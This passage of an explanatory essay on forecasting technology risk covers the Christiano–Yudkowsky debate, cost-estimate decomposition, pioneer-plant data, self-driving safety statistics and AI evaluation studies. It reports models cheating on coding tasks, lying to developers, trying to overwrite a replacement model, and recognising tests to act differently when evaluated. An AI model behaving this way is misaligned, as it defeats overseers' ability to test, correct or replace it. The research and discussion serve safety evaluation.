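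Christiano expects step-by-step testing to help a lot, partly because developers can keep training and testing as a system improves, rather than taking a method that works on a weak system and applying it to a vastly stronger one in a single leap. He also doubts that an AI could hide its abilities for long while waiting for a chance to take over. Training rewards impressive results, so a system that held back would score worse, and training would tend to change it. People can therefore expect to see an AI do something slightly less extraordinary before anyone has one that can do something extraordinary. Researchers can also study deception directly, before any system is good enough at it to be dangerous.

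In the discussion of the *non-review*, an alignment researcher extends the example of Bob, arguing that developers will have many Bobs, each more capable than the last. One does an intern's work, a later one manages a team, and another might run a town. The final Bob could come as a complete surprise only if all the earlier ones had hidden their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. The researcher thinks it more likely that people will see a series of growing failures. They could still explain those failures away and end in disaster, but they would have "had many shots and missed them all".

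Suppose the same fault runs through ten generations of models, and the tests on each generation have a 30% chance of catching it. If those chances are independent, the fault escapes all ten rounds only about 3% of the time. But if the fault has no visible effect until a model could win, every round misses it for the same reason, and ten clean results are hardly better evidence than one.

Christiano's side thinks AI is closer to the first case, and Yudkowsky's side the second. A reply to *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a defence of the book against one of its reviewers, describes the crux as whether gradual progress gives people more than one shot. Gradual progress clearly gives people more than one chance to learn, but it doesn't give them a second chance with the first system that could win, because someone still has to take the final step to that system, however small it is.

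The failures seen so far fit Christiano's view better. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves list models that cheated on coding problems, lied to their developers or, in one laboratory test, tried to overwrite the model meant to replace them. All these systems were weak enough to study and retrain. So much early misbehaviour would be surprising if dangerous tendencies stayed hidden until the end.

That evidence may be getting less reliable, though. A model that recognises a test may behave well during it but keep the underlying tendency to misbehave. Retraining can have the same effect, so a falling rate of bad behaviour might mean that the model has improved or only that the problem has become harder to detect. One critic in the same discussion therefore wants developers to bring today's failures close to zero before they build anything stronger, although another warns that lower rates can easily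 be mistaken for progress. OpenAI's case for staged release depends heavily on the reliability of this evidence, since it assumes that developers will learn from each model how to make the next one safe.

### Christiano's warning

Christiano does not think gradual progress makes AI safe. In 2022 he thought powerful AI had a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity. He argued that companies can probably build profitable products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it until it is too late. He expected this to make the problem much harder for institutions, but not so much harder for scientists.

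By November 2026 he was more worried. He told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a person trying to stop the US military. He thought many people would be reasonably likely to die. In another of the lectures he said that AI systems can tell when they are being tested and are already adjusting their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

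In an interview a few days later (*Paul Christiano*; Patel, 2026), Christiano put the risk of a takeover in the next year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and higher if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions that would slow them down. If they didn't slow down, he saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year. He didn't think any single current approach had better than even odds of keeping it under control. He had just joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, but was speaking for himself.

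These views are compatible with his reply to Yudkowsky, because AI can pass through every intermediate level of ability in a few months. If five generations appeared in a year, people would have about ten weeks to study each one, and would probably spend part of that time finding out whether the model had detected their tests. Gradual progress helps only if developers have time to learn from each step and are willing to stop when the results are bad.

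Christiano therefore wants AI companies to stop work on better algorithms for now. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, quotes him as saying, "I think they should stop that right now." He told Patel that the pause should last until the companies can protect their model weights and research secrets from theft. Otherwise China could steal a superintelligence while a company was still developing it. The company might then see its own models going wrong and be unable to slow down, because someone else would have them too.

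## Do estimates built from parts find the real difficulty?

Supporters and critics of decomposition are each right about some kinds of estimate. Supporters expect people to judge parts better than wholes. An engineer with no idea what a new factory will cost may know the price of a pump, and if she guesses too high on the pumps and too low on the pipes, the errors partly cancel. Critics expect the errors to add up, because she may be wrong in the same direction each time and can price only the parts she has thought of.

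### Guessing large numbers

MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, ask readers to imagine a new magazine about raising exotic animals. People know it would sell somewhere between 1,000 and 100 million copies, even though most would say they have no idea. They could use more of what they know by multiplying estimates of the number of households, the share that keep exotic animals and the share of those that would subscribe.

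MacGregor and Armstrong expected decomposition to help if the total is hard to judge directly, if people can judge the parts with proportionally smaller errors, and if those errors don't all run in the same direction. The last condition matters because multiplication compounds errors. If two parts are each 20% too high, the product is 44% too high (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44). With five such parts, it is about 149% too high. But if one part is 20% too high and another is 20% too low, the product is only 4% too low (1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96).

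The 280 participants, recruited through the University of Oregon's daily newspaper, made 1,078 estimates on ten problems. Some, chosen at random, estimated each total directly, while the others estimated its parts. The table gives the typical error ratio, which is the estimate divided by the true value, or the reverse if the estimate was too low. A ratio of 1 means the estimate was exact, and a ratio of 10 means it was ten times the true value or a tenth of it.

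| Quantity | True value | Error ratio, direct | Error ratio, from parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin (inches) | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| US bank failures in a year | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area of the US (square miles) | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
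| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Bushels of wheat grown in the world per year | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |

Splitting helped with five of the six large quantities and hurt with three of the four small ones. Several of the differences could be due to chance, including those for presidents, bank failures, shoes and trousers. Splitting clearly helped with area, car accidents, wheat and the coin, and clearly hurt with Argentine immigrants.

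Splitting doesn't help people count presidents, which isn't surprising because most already have a good idea of the number. But it also didn't help them estimate Argentine immigration, which they rated their knowledge of at only about 2 out of 10, so being unsure of a total is not enough to make splitting worthwhile. To work from parts, they had to estimate the US population, and the median answer was wrong by a factor of about two. Their answers for each part also varied as much as the direct estimates of the total did, so the parts were about as hard to estimate as the total.

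MacGregor and Armstrong also reanalysed two earlier studies. For six large and uncertain quantities in one study, estimating from parts cut the typical error ratio from 99.3 to 3.0. For three in the other, it cut the ratio from 18.0 to 5.7. Estimating from parts made no overall difference to the remaining six problems. The boundary between large and small is somewhat arbitrary, and MacGregor and Armstrong moved it slightly, from more than seven digits to at least seven, after seeing the earlier data.

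Splitting a problem into parts mainly prevented wild guesses and didn't make close estimates more common. Across the ten problems in the new experiment, 9% of the estimates built from parts came within 10% of the truth, compared with 11% of the direct ones. Splitting is therefore worth trying for a developer who doesn't know whether a project will cost $10 million or $1 billion, but it may do little for one choosing between $10 million and $11 million. MacGregor and Armstrong suggest testing both methods on about 20 people first, and splitting the problem only if the estimates built from parts vary less than the direct ones.

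### Multiplying probabilities

Developers often want to estimate a project's chance of success rather than a quantity. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky warns that multiplying the chances of the separate steps tends to make almost anything look unlikely.

His main example is a forecast from August 2015, in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. After Trump had passed four of them, the same reasoning gave him a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put it at 74%. Trump won the nomination, but events with a 2% chance sometimes happen, so his win alone doesn't prove that the forecast was bad. The gap between 25% and 74% is better evidence, because it suggests that the later stages weren't independent 50%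 chances.

Yudkowsky thinks Silver probably judged the later stages as they looked in August, rather than as they would look if Trump had already won the earlier ones. The chance that two steps both succeed is the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second *given that the first has succeeded*. Suppose a new battery needs two breakthroughs, each with a 50% chance as things stand, and both depend on whether the team understands a certain material. If achieving the first would raise the chance of the second to 80%, the chance of both is 40%, not 25%.

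People may also forget that there is more than one way to reach a goal, so not every listed step is necessary. And they tend to avoid probabilities near 0 or 100%. If a project needs seven steps and somebody gives each a 0.8 chance of success, the project's chance is 21% (0.8^7). At 0.9 per step, it is 48%. Few people could confidently choose between 0.8 and 0.9 for a single step, yet using 0.9 for every step more than doubles the answer. A sceptic can lower the answer further by listing more steps. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that Trump's chances of passing the last two stages must have been something like 80% and 90%, which would have sounded overconfident without a prediction market to support them.

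The same habit can exaggerate danger. Suppose engineers list ten independent ways a product could fail and give each a 5% chance because 1% sounds complacent. They would then estimate about a 40% chance of at least one failure. If the correct figure for each was 1%, the overall chance is about 10%.

Yudkowsky also criticised Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman replies that he had made each probability depend on the earlier steps going well, and that he saw only one realistic route to success. He concedes that it is hard to properly imagine that several surprising things have already happened. He also later corrected his first version, which had so many categories for "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure.

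Kaufman still thinks the method is good because it makes people think through each step and helps them avoid the planning fallacy, the habit of expecting projects to go more smoothly than they do. He says it also works well for forecasting what share of people will complete the steps to becoming customers, and much better than guessing that share directly. But a company can usually measure those steps using data from thousands of past customers. Someone building the first machine of its kind has no such record and must rely on the judgments that Yudkowsky distrusts.

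Multiplying conditional probabilities is correct mathematics, so the disagreement is about how well people estimate them. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* looks for experiments that could settle this and finds little evidence either way. It quotes a 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, who found that researchers had seldom compared forecasts built from parts with those of a control group. The successes they describe mostly involve splitting a series of past figures into a trend, a seasonal pattern and random variation, which is quite different from multiplying the chances of one-off events. They also note that splitting can reduce accuracy if the parts are less familiar than the whole, or if people get tired of making many judgments.

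These problems matter more to an investor who wants the overall odds than to an engineer deciding what to work on first. Suppose three parts have true chances of success of 95%, 90% and 10%, and a cautious engineer estimates them closer to the middle, at 80%, 75% and 25%. Multiplying the chances gives about 15% instead of 9%, but the same part is still clearly the hardest. So the engineer can estimate the whole poorly and still rank the parts well, provided the hardest part is on the list.

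### Can AI forecasters name the parts that matter?

AI models can forecast hundreds of events under the same conditions, which makes methods easier to compare. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) took 500 questions such as "Will US regulators approve this eye drug by the end of 2025?" An AI agent wrote three to five smaller questions for each. GPT-5 researched and forecast the answers to these, and Gemini 3 Pro read the results before forecasting the answer to the original question.

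Bosse and colleagues measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. Using the smaller questions improved the score from 0.141 to 0.132. When they repeatedly drew random samples from the results, the forecasts that used the smaller questions did better in 94.4% of the samples.

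That is a modest gain, and splitting may not be the cause. The forecasts that used smaller questions also drew on more research, some of it two days more recent. The improvement came from probabilities that more closely matched how often events happened, while the model became slightly worse at separating events that would happen from those that wouldn't. The model also used the smaller forecasts as evidence instead of multiplying them, so the experiment doesn't test the method Yudkowsky criticises.

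Splitting a question this way works only if the smaller questions are the ones that matter. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models can name those questions in advance. The paper defines a *crux* as a smaller question on which a model's forecasts disagree and whose answer could have changed the conclusion. For 59 college basketball games, a model read scouting reports and predicted what its forecasts would disagree about. The researchers then compared nine of its forecasts for each game, two at a time, to find the actual disagreements.

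Before one game, the model suggested that free throws might be decisive. Its forecasts actually disagreed on, among other things, whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. Reber and colleagues grouped roughly equivalent cruxes and found that only 13.4% of the groups contained both a predicted crux and a real one, compared with 39.2% when they shuffled the labels "predicted" and "real" at random. For 15 events on the forecasting site Metaculus, the share was 39.9%, compared with 70.9% after shuffling. Cruxes extracted from a single finished forecast came closer to the full set but still missed many.

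The result suggests that a list of hard parts written before working through a problem can be a poor guide to what the answer will depend on. Engineers should therefore revise their lists as they learn, as GAO recommends for critical technologies. The result is weaker evidence about whether the models overlooked anything important, because Reber and colleagues counted every crux equally, and a disagreement between forecasts may concern something that barely affects the event. The models that predicted the cruxes were also small, and on Metaculus the model had not seen the search results used in the forecasts.

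Another test, CruxBench, avoids part of this problem by scoring a crux by how far its answer moves a prediction market. Reber and colleagues report that the strongest model scored 0.016 bits, narrowly above a baseline that picked the timing at random and scored 0.007.

### What pioneer plants cost

Industrial projects provide evidence closer to a developer's problem. *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (Merrow, Phillips and Myers, 1981) covers 44 plants in the United States and Canada that made chemicals and fuels or processed minerals. The research institute RAND did the study for the US Department of Energy, which needed to know how far to trust cost estimates for synthetic fuel plants. Most of the plants used some new technology, and a few were standard plants included for comparison. The companies chose which plants to submit, although RAND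 asked them not to choose any just because it had gone badly.

Merrow and colleagues compared 106 cost estimates for 40 of the plants with the plants' final costs. They first removed the effects of inflation, strikes, bad weather, new regulations and owners' decisions to build something different. The table shows each kind of estimate as a share of the final cost.

| Kind of estimate | Range the industry expected | Average | Number of estimates |
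|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (during research and development) | 60–140% | 49% | 7 |
| 1 | 70–130% | 62% | 18 |
| 2 | 80–120% | 78% | 30 |
| 3 | 90–110% | 83% | 27 |
| 4 (after detailed engineering) | 95–105% | 93% | 24 |

The earliest estimates averaged less than half the final cost. They improved as engineers learned more, but at every stage the average fell below the range the industry considered normal. Merrow and colleagues found that outside causes such as inflation, regulation and bad luck, which people in the industry often blamed, explained only about a quarter of the average shortfall.

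Most of the rest came from needs the engineers hadn't yet discovered. An early estimate often scales up the cost of existing plants or equipment, while a later one can use suppliers' quotations. Neither can include a cleaning step or a tougher alloy that nobody knows the process requires. Such discoveries usually add to the cost, so the errors don't cancel out, as critics of decomposition predict.

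But the size of the shortfall was fairly predictable. It was larger when more of the plant used unproven technology and when engineers had done less work on the site. For every additional 10% of the estimated cost that came from unproven steps, the estimate covered about 3 percentage points less of the final cost. A company could therefore learn something useful about the missing costs by measuring how much of the plant was new, even though it couldn't say what those costs would be.

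### An equation for how well a plant will run

Merrow and colleagues next looked at how much each plant produced 7 to 12 months after it started, as a percentage of the output its designers intended. Companies normally assumed 85% to 95%. Of the 43 plants with data, 22 fell below 85%, and nearly a quarter produced half their intended output or less. Such low output can ruin a plant's finances. In one of the report's examples, a shale oil plant running at 85% could earn its owners a 15% return by selling its oil for less than $40 a barrel, but at 50% it would need more than $60.

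Four facts about a plant predicted most of the differences in performance:

performance = 85.77 − 9.69*N* + 0.33*B* − 4.12*W* − 17.91*S*

*N* is the number of process steps that nobody had used commercially. *B* is the percentage of the plant's heat and mass balances that engineers knew from earlier plants. These balances are calculations of how much energy and material enter and leave each step, and engineers need them to size equipment. *W* is a rating from 0 to 5 for how much trouble waste handling caused during development. *S* is 1 if the plant mainly processes solids and 0 if it processes liquids or gases.

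Suppose a plant has three new steps, engineers know 50% of the balances from earlier plants, waste handling rates a 2, and the plant processes solids. The equation gives 85.77 − 29.07 + 16.5 − 8.24 − 17.91, or about 47% of the intended output. With one new step instead of three, it gives about 66%. The real improvement might be larger, since engineers would probably already know more of the balances in a plant with fewer new steps.

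The number of new steps in a plant predicted its performance better than the new steps' share of all steps or of the cost. In a continuous process, one failed step can stop everything, even if it was cheap and many other steps are reliable. The nine plants with no new steps averaged 94% of their intended output, and the others averaged 66%. Merrow and colleagues therefore suggest that companies introduce new steps one at a time where they can, instead of building the best plant they can imagine all at once.

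Merrow and colleagues also expected new combinations of proven steps to cause trouble, but neither the number of those combinations nor the total number of steps improved the prediction. This is some evidence against the worry that proven parts often fail when combined, at least in chemical plants. But the balances may account for some of these interactions. If the first of ten steps is new, engineers can't be sure what will flow into the other nine, whereas they can know nearly everything that comes before the last step if only that one is new. The researchers suspect this is why the balances predict performance so well.

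The equation accounts for 90% of the variation in performance (an R² of 0.90), but this was measured on the same 43 plants the researchers used to create it. They had about 400 facts on each plant and tried many of them before settling on four, so some of the fit may be luck. The engineers also rated waste-handling problems after the plants had started running, so knowing how a plant had turned out could have influenced their ratings. The equation can't be taken literally at the extremes, because it predicts that a plant with no new steps, fully known balances, no waste problems and no solids would produce 119% of its intended output.

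Merrow and colleagues advise companies to fit a similar equation to their own past projects and to be careful about using these exact numbers for a new plant. They think the equation may still help distinguish a risky plant from a safe one, even if the numbers are far off.

### Trying an equation on new cases

The best way to check such an equation is to test it on cases that weren't used to create it. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Forecasting* with an equation for predicting faults in AI models. Training a language model on examples with a narrow flaw, such as business advice that flatters the customer, sometimes makes the model misbehave much more widely. Chen and colleagues wanted to predict this before training.

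The researchers combined four measurements in an equation. The first two were how often the fault had appeared after earlier training runs and how often the model already showed it. For the other two, an AI model read the training data and scored how consistently the data pushed towards that fault and how strongly it pushed towards misbehaviour in general. The researchers fitted the equation to results from 12 weaker models, then tested it on 426 cases involving five stronger models and sets of training data that they had kept out of the fitting.

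If you pick one case where the fault increased and one where it didn't, the equation gives the first a higher probability about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Leading AI models scored between 48% and 65% when Chen and colleagues simply asked them for a forecast. One of those models, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5% when the researchers also gave it the four measurements.

But GPT-5.6 Sol was much worse than the equation at turning the measurements into probabilities, with a Brier score of 0.206 compared with 0.134. The faults increased in about 22% of the test cases, so answering 22% every time would have scored better, at about 0.17. In this experiment, good measurements of the parts were enough to rank the cases by risk, but estimating the size of the risk required a record of earlier outcomes.

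This is a stronger test than the one behind RAND's 0.90, although the task was narrow. Chen and colleagues trained on only 1,000 examples at a time and measured faults with multiple-choice questions, which may not reflect how a model behaves in conversation. Their equation also forecasts only the 16 kinds of fault they listed.

### Starting with mature or immature technology

A count of new parts treats them all alike, but the readiness levels in GAO's assessments show how far developers have proved each one. In *Better Management of Technology Development Can Improve Weapon System Outcomes* (1999), GAO examined 23 technologies from six companies and five US weapons programmes. GAO asked managers what readiness level each technology had reached when it went into a product, and compared the answers with what happened next. The table shows the four products for which GAO gives final or substantial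 results.

| Product | Readiness levels at the start | Cost growth | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comanche helicopter | 3 to 5 | 101% | 120% |
| BAT anti-tank weapon | 2 to 3 | 88% | 62% |
| Hughes HS-702 satellite | 6 | None | None |
| Ford Jaguar car | 8 | None | None |

The BAT was supposed to find distant tanks by their sound. The Army knew little about whether its listening technology could do this when it began the programme. Looking back for GAO's review, managers judged that the technology had been at only level 2 then. Ford, by contrast, had worked on voice controls for over ten years before including them in the design of a new Jaguar.

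Four products are too few to show how much of the difference is due to readiness. GAO chose companies with a reputation for developing products well, so those companies may have managed everything else better too. The Comanche also suffered from changes to its funding, scope and pace. A satellite or a car may be easier to develop than a stealthy helicopter. Ford and Hughes had no delays after their products officially began, but they had already spent years on the technologies.

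Still, the comparison is consistent with RAND's larger study. Two of the weapons programmes, an attack submarine and an amphibious vehicle, matured their key technologies first, much as the companies did. By 1999 both had stayed within 15% of their cost and schedule estimates, although neither was finished.

### Which difficulties a count of new parts can reveal

Counting new parts works best for estimating how hard it will be to make something run as its designers intended. A chemical engineer can say fairly clearly which steps in a process are new, often as soon as there is a basic diagram, and can then judge from past plants roughly how much trouble each new step brings. Developers of a technology with no similar predecessors can still count the new parts, but have little basis for turning that count into a cost or a probability.

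Software and AI are harder to count. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, but the updated model flattered users too much. A record of earlier updates might have shown that releases with more changes go wrong more often. That would have been a reason to test the combination more carefully or to release the changes separately, but not to test for flattery in particular.

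Counting the unproven steps also doesn't show what effects a technology will have when it works. A plant that uses only proven steps can pollute a river, and an antibiotic that passes every trial can still breed resistant bacteria. Those difficulties depend on how many people use the product and how they use it, so developers need evidence from actual use, starting with trials small enough to stop.

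## Does a small trial predict what happens in wide use?

A trial small enough to stop may be too small to reveal the failures that matter. A larger trial solves that problem, but its results can still mislead. The people, places and requests in the trial may differ from those in wide use, and a person or a machine may behave differently during a test.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose the heating firm's controllers run in 200 homes and none of them overheats. If every controller has the same chance *p* of overheating, and one failure doesn't make another more likely, the chance that *n* controllers all escape is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By the usual standard of 95% confidence, the firm can rule out any value of *p* that would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. The borderline value satisfies

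(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. If no controller overheats in 200 homes, the firm can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1.5% of its controllers will overheat. In a million homes, that could still mean nearly 15,000 overheating. The true number may be far lower, but a trial of this size can't show that.

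By the same formula, the firm needs a trial of about 30,000 homes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a fault that affects 1 controller in 10,000. With 200 homes, the chance is about 2%.

### How far a car must drive

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. In 2013, crashes killed 1.09 people for every 100 million miles that Americans drove. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance a fleet would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than human drivers'. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles per hour, day and night, would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

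This is a minimum because it assumes nobody dies. The same test would take about 435 million miles with one death and about 580 million with two.

Measuring the death rate takes much longer than showing that it is below some limit. Chance typically moves a count of *x* deaths up or down by about √*x*, so the 95% margin of error is about 1.96/√*x* of the count. A 20% margin requires about 96 deaths. At the human death rate, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to reach that count, which would take the same hundred cars about 400 years.

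*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND, Mobileye and Volvo all based such estimates on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, which is inaccurate when there are only a few crashes. But the figure of 275 million miles doesn't depend on it.

Less serious harm is much quicker to measure. Americans reported 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so a fleet could show that it matches that rate by driving about 4 million miles without an injury. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show before release, by test-driving alone, that their cars caused few enough deaths.

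### Waymo's record

Waymo has released its driverless taxis city by city and runs them in several US cities. By the end of June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The table compares their crashes with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts are approximate because they are calculated from the crash reductions Waymo publishes.

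| Kind of crash | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

These are Waymo's own figures, but the company publishes the data behind them so others can check them. The figures for human drivers come from police records, which Waymo adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human count of injury crashes, because about a third of them go unreported.

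Waymo's mileage is now close to RAND's 275 million miles, but this doesn't show whether its cars kill fewer people. RAND assumed no deaths and used the national death rate for all roads, whereas Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways. Waymo considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant comparison of deaths alone. It counts deaths together with serious injuries, because a car that caused few serious injuries but many deaths would look safe if only injuries were counted. The large drop in serious crashes makes a drop in deaths likely, provided the two have similar causes.

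Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and put its software in the place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about the mistakes people make, but it can't reveal a new kind of fatal mistake that only the software would make.

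An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), also found a large reduction. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. IIHS counted only crashes that a typical driver would report to the police. This standard greatly affects the count, because only 22% of the 736 crashes IIHS examined from all self-driving companies met it. IIHS couldn't calculate crash rates for the other companies because they don't publish their mileage.

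Waymo also keeps changing its cars and software, so no single version has driven all 271 million miles. Data from the latest version alone would be more relevant to the cars now on the road, but would cover fewer miles. Any developer that improves its product during a long trial faces this trade-off.

### Forecasting failures that haven't appeared

A developer can ask an AI model the same question a thousand times, whereas a road test can't be repeated in identical traffic. Suppose a model refuses 99 times out of 100 when asked how to make a dangerous gas. It will probably pass a test that asks once, but asking many times will show that it gives a harmful answer about 1% of the time.

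In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these small chances to predict failures across far more queries. Their method has four steps.

1. Collect a set of test queries and estimate each one's chance *p* of producing the bad output.
2. Turn each chance into a score, *ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln(1/*n*) = *aψ* + *b*, where 1/*n* is the share of queries that score at least *ψ*.
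4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected after release, read off the score, and turn it back into a chance with *p* = exp(−exp(−*ψ*)).

The slope *a* is negative because high scores are rare. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that engineers also use to estimate the height of a once-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

For example, suppose the riskiest 1 query in 100 has at least a 0.01% chance of producing the bad output, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 has at least a 0.1% chance. Between the two, −ln *p* falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If the line stays straight, it falls by another quarter with every further tenfold increase, to 5.2 (a chance of about 0.6%) for the riskiest query in 10,000 and 3.9 (about 2%) for the riskiest in 100,000. So a developer who had tested 1,000 queries without seeing the bad output could still expect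 one query in 100,000 to produce it about once in every 50 attempts.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100,000 queries for each. In most experiments, they calculated the chance that a model would give one particular harmful answer. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest chance among 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all the combinations of numbers of queries they tried, they came that close in 72% of cases. Their method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

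A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1% could mean a true rate anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. But such a forecast is more informative than counting failures. By the rule of three, 900 harmless answers show only that the failure rate is probably below 0.33%, which would allow about 300 harmful answers in 90,000.

The chance of at least one harmful answer also grows with the number of queries. It equals 1 minus the product of every query's chance of a harmless answer. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, there is about a 63% chance that at least one will, even though no single query looks dangerous.

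The method assumes that the test queries and the real ones come from the same source, and Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when they don't. If none of 900 queries from ordinary users come from someone trying to trick the model, the line shows how risk grows with more ordinary users but gives little information about a determined attacker who changes tactics after each refusal. The line also depends on only ten points, and the researchers extended it to at most 500,000 queries, whereas popular models answer billions a day.

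### When the cases change

The economist John List studies why programmes that succeed in trials often achieve less when governments or companies expand them. In *The Voltage Effect* (2022) he argues that some early successes were luck, which is the problem of too few cases, and that others depended on unusual participants or conditions. Some programmes also have side effects that appear only when many people take part, as when a million heat pumps start at once.

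One of List's own studies tested a product much like the heating firm's controller. Engineers had estimated that smart thermostats would save a good deal of energy. In *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies* (2022), Brandon, List and colleagues installed them in randomly chosen homes, followed energy use for 18 months, and found little evidence of any saving. The engineers had assumed that people would keep the efficient settings, but residents changed them, and the thermostats' records showed that this cancelled much of the benefit.

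A large trial can have the same problem. The economist Hunt Allcott examined 111 randomised trials of a programme that sends households reports comparing their energy use with their neighbours'. The trials covered 8.6 million households, more than 75,000 each on average. Yet forecasts based on the first ten sites were much too optimistic for the next 101. Electricity companies in environmentally minded areas had joined first, and their customers responded more strongly. Companies also tended to start with households that used a lot of energy and had more to save.

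The developer usually chooses who takes part in a trial, and it has good reasons to start with keen customers who forgive mistakes. But the results may then not hold for other customers. List recommends designing the first trial around the conditions the product will face at full scale. If the heating firm will eventually need 2,000 installers, it should hire some ordinary installers for the trial homes rather than send its ten best.

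Waymo's results also depend on the place. On the streets where Waymo operates, human drivers have serious crashes about four times as often per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix. IIHS found that Waymo's cars crashed 76% less often than human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% less often in San Francisco. In Austin they crashed 4% more often, though they had driven relatively little there. None of the cities in Waymo's record gets much snow, so its 271 million miles are little help in predicting how the cars would handle a Minneapolis winter. A far smaller trial in Minneapolis would be more useful for that than another 100 million miles in Phoenix.

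### Machines that recognise a test

In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise official emissions tests and turn on their full pollution controls only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers discovered the problem by measuring emissions during ordinary driving. Testing more cars in the laboratory would not have revealed it, because they would all have passed.

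Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but an AI model may come to distinguish tests from real use without anyone intending it. Researchers call this ability *evaluation awareness*. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) showed OpenAI's GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. It classified at least 98.9% of the records from every group of standard tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations. It recognized the tests from clues such as exam-style questions.

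A model may be able to recognise a test without acting differently because of it. But in tests designed to reveal misaligned behaviour, the model's written reasoning explicitly included the possibility that it was being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real use. Reasoning about how someone would oversee or grade its work was more common in both settings, at 62% to 76% in those tests and 0.12% in real use. An automated monitor judged that such reasoning affected the model's decisions more often in the tests than in realistic conversations.

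### Rehearsing a release with old conversations

To make tests resemble ordinary use, Williams and colleagues at OpenAI took conversations between real people and an earlier model, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user. The new model then wrote the next reply. Another AI model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to deceiving users about which tools the new model had used. The researchers used the share of replies with each problem to forecast how often it would occur after release.

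Once the new model was in use, the researchers ran the same graders on its real conversations to see how accurate the forecasts were. In all, they analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

The simplest useful forecast is whether a problem will become more or less common. When the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For the types of forbidden content that could be compared, it was right in 12 of 13 cases, while OpenAI's usual test, which uses difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave, was right in 7.

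Forecasting the actual rates was harder. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The table shows how often the simulation's forecast for GPT-5.4 came closer to the real rate than two alternatives did.

| Alternative forecast | All categories it covers | Categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Assume the previous model's rate | 11 of 20 | 8 of 11 |
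| Estimate from difficult prompts | 6 of 9 | 4 of 4 |

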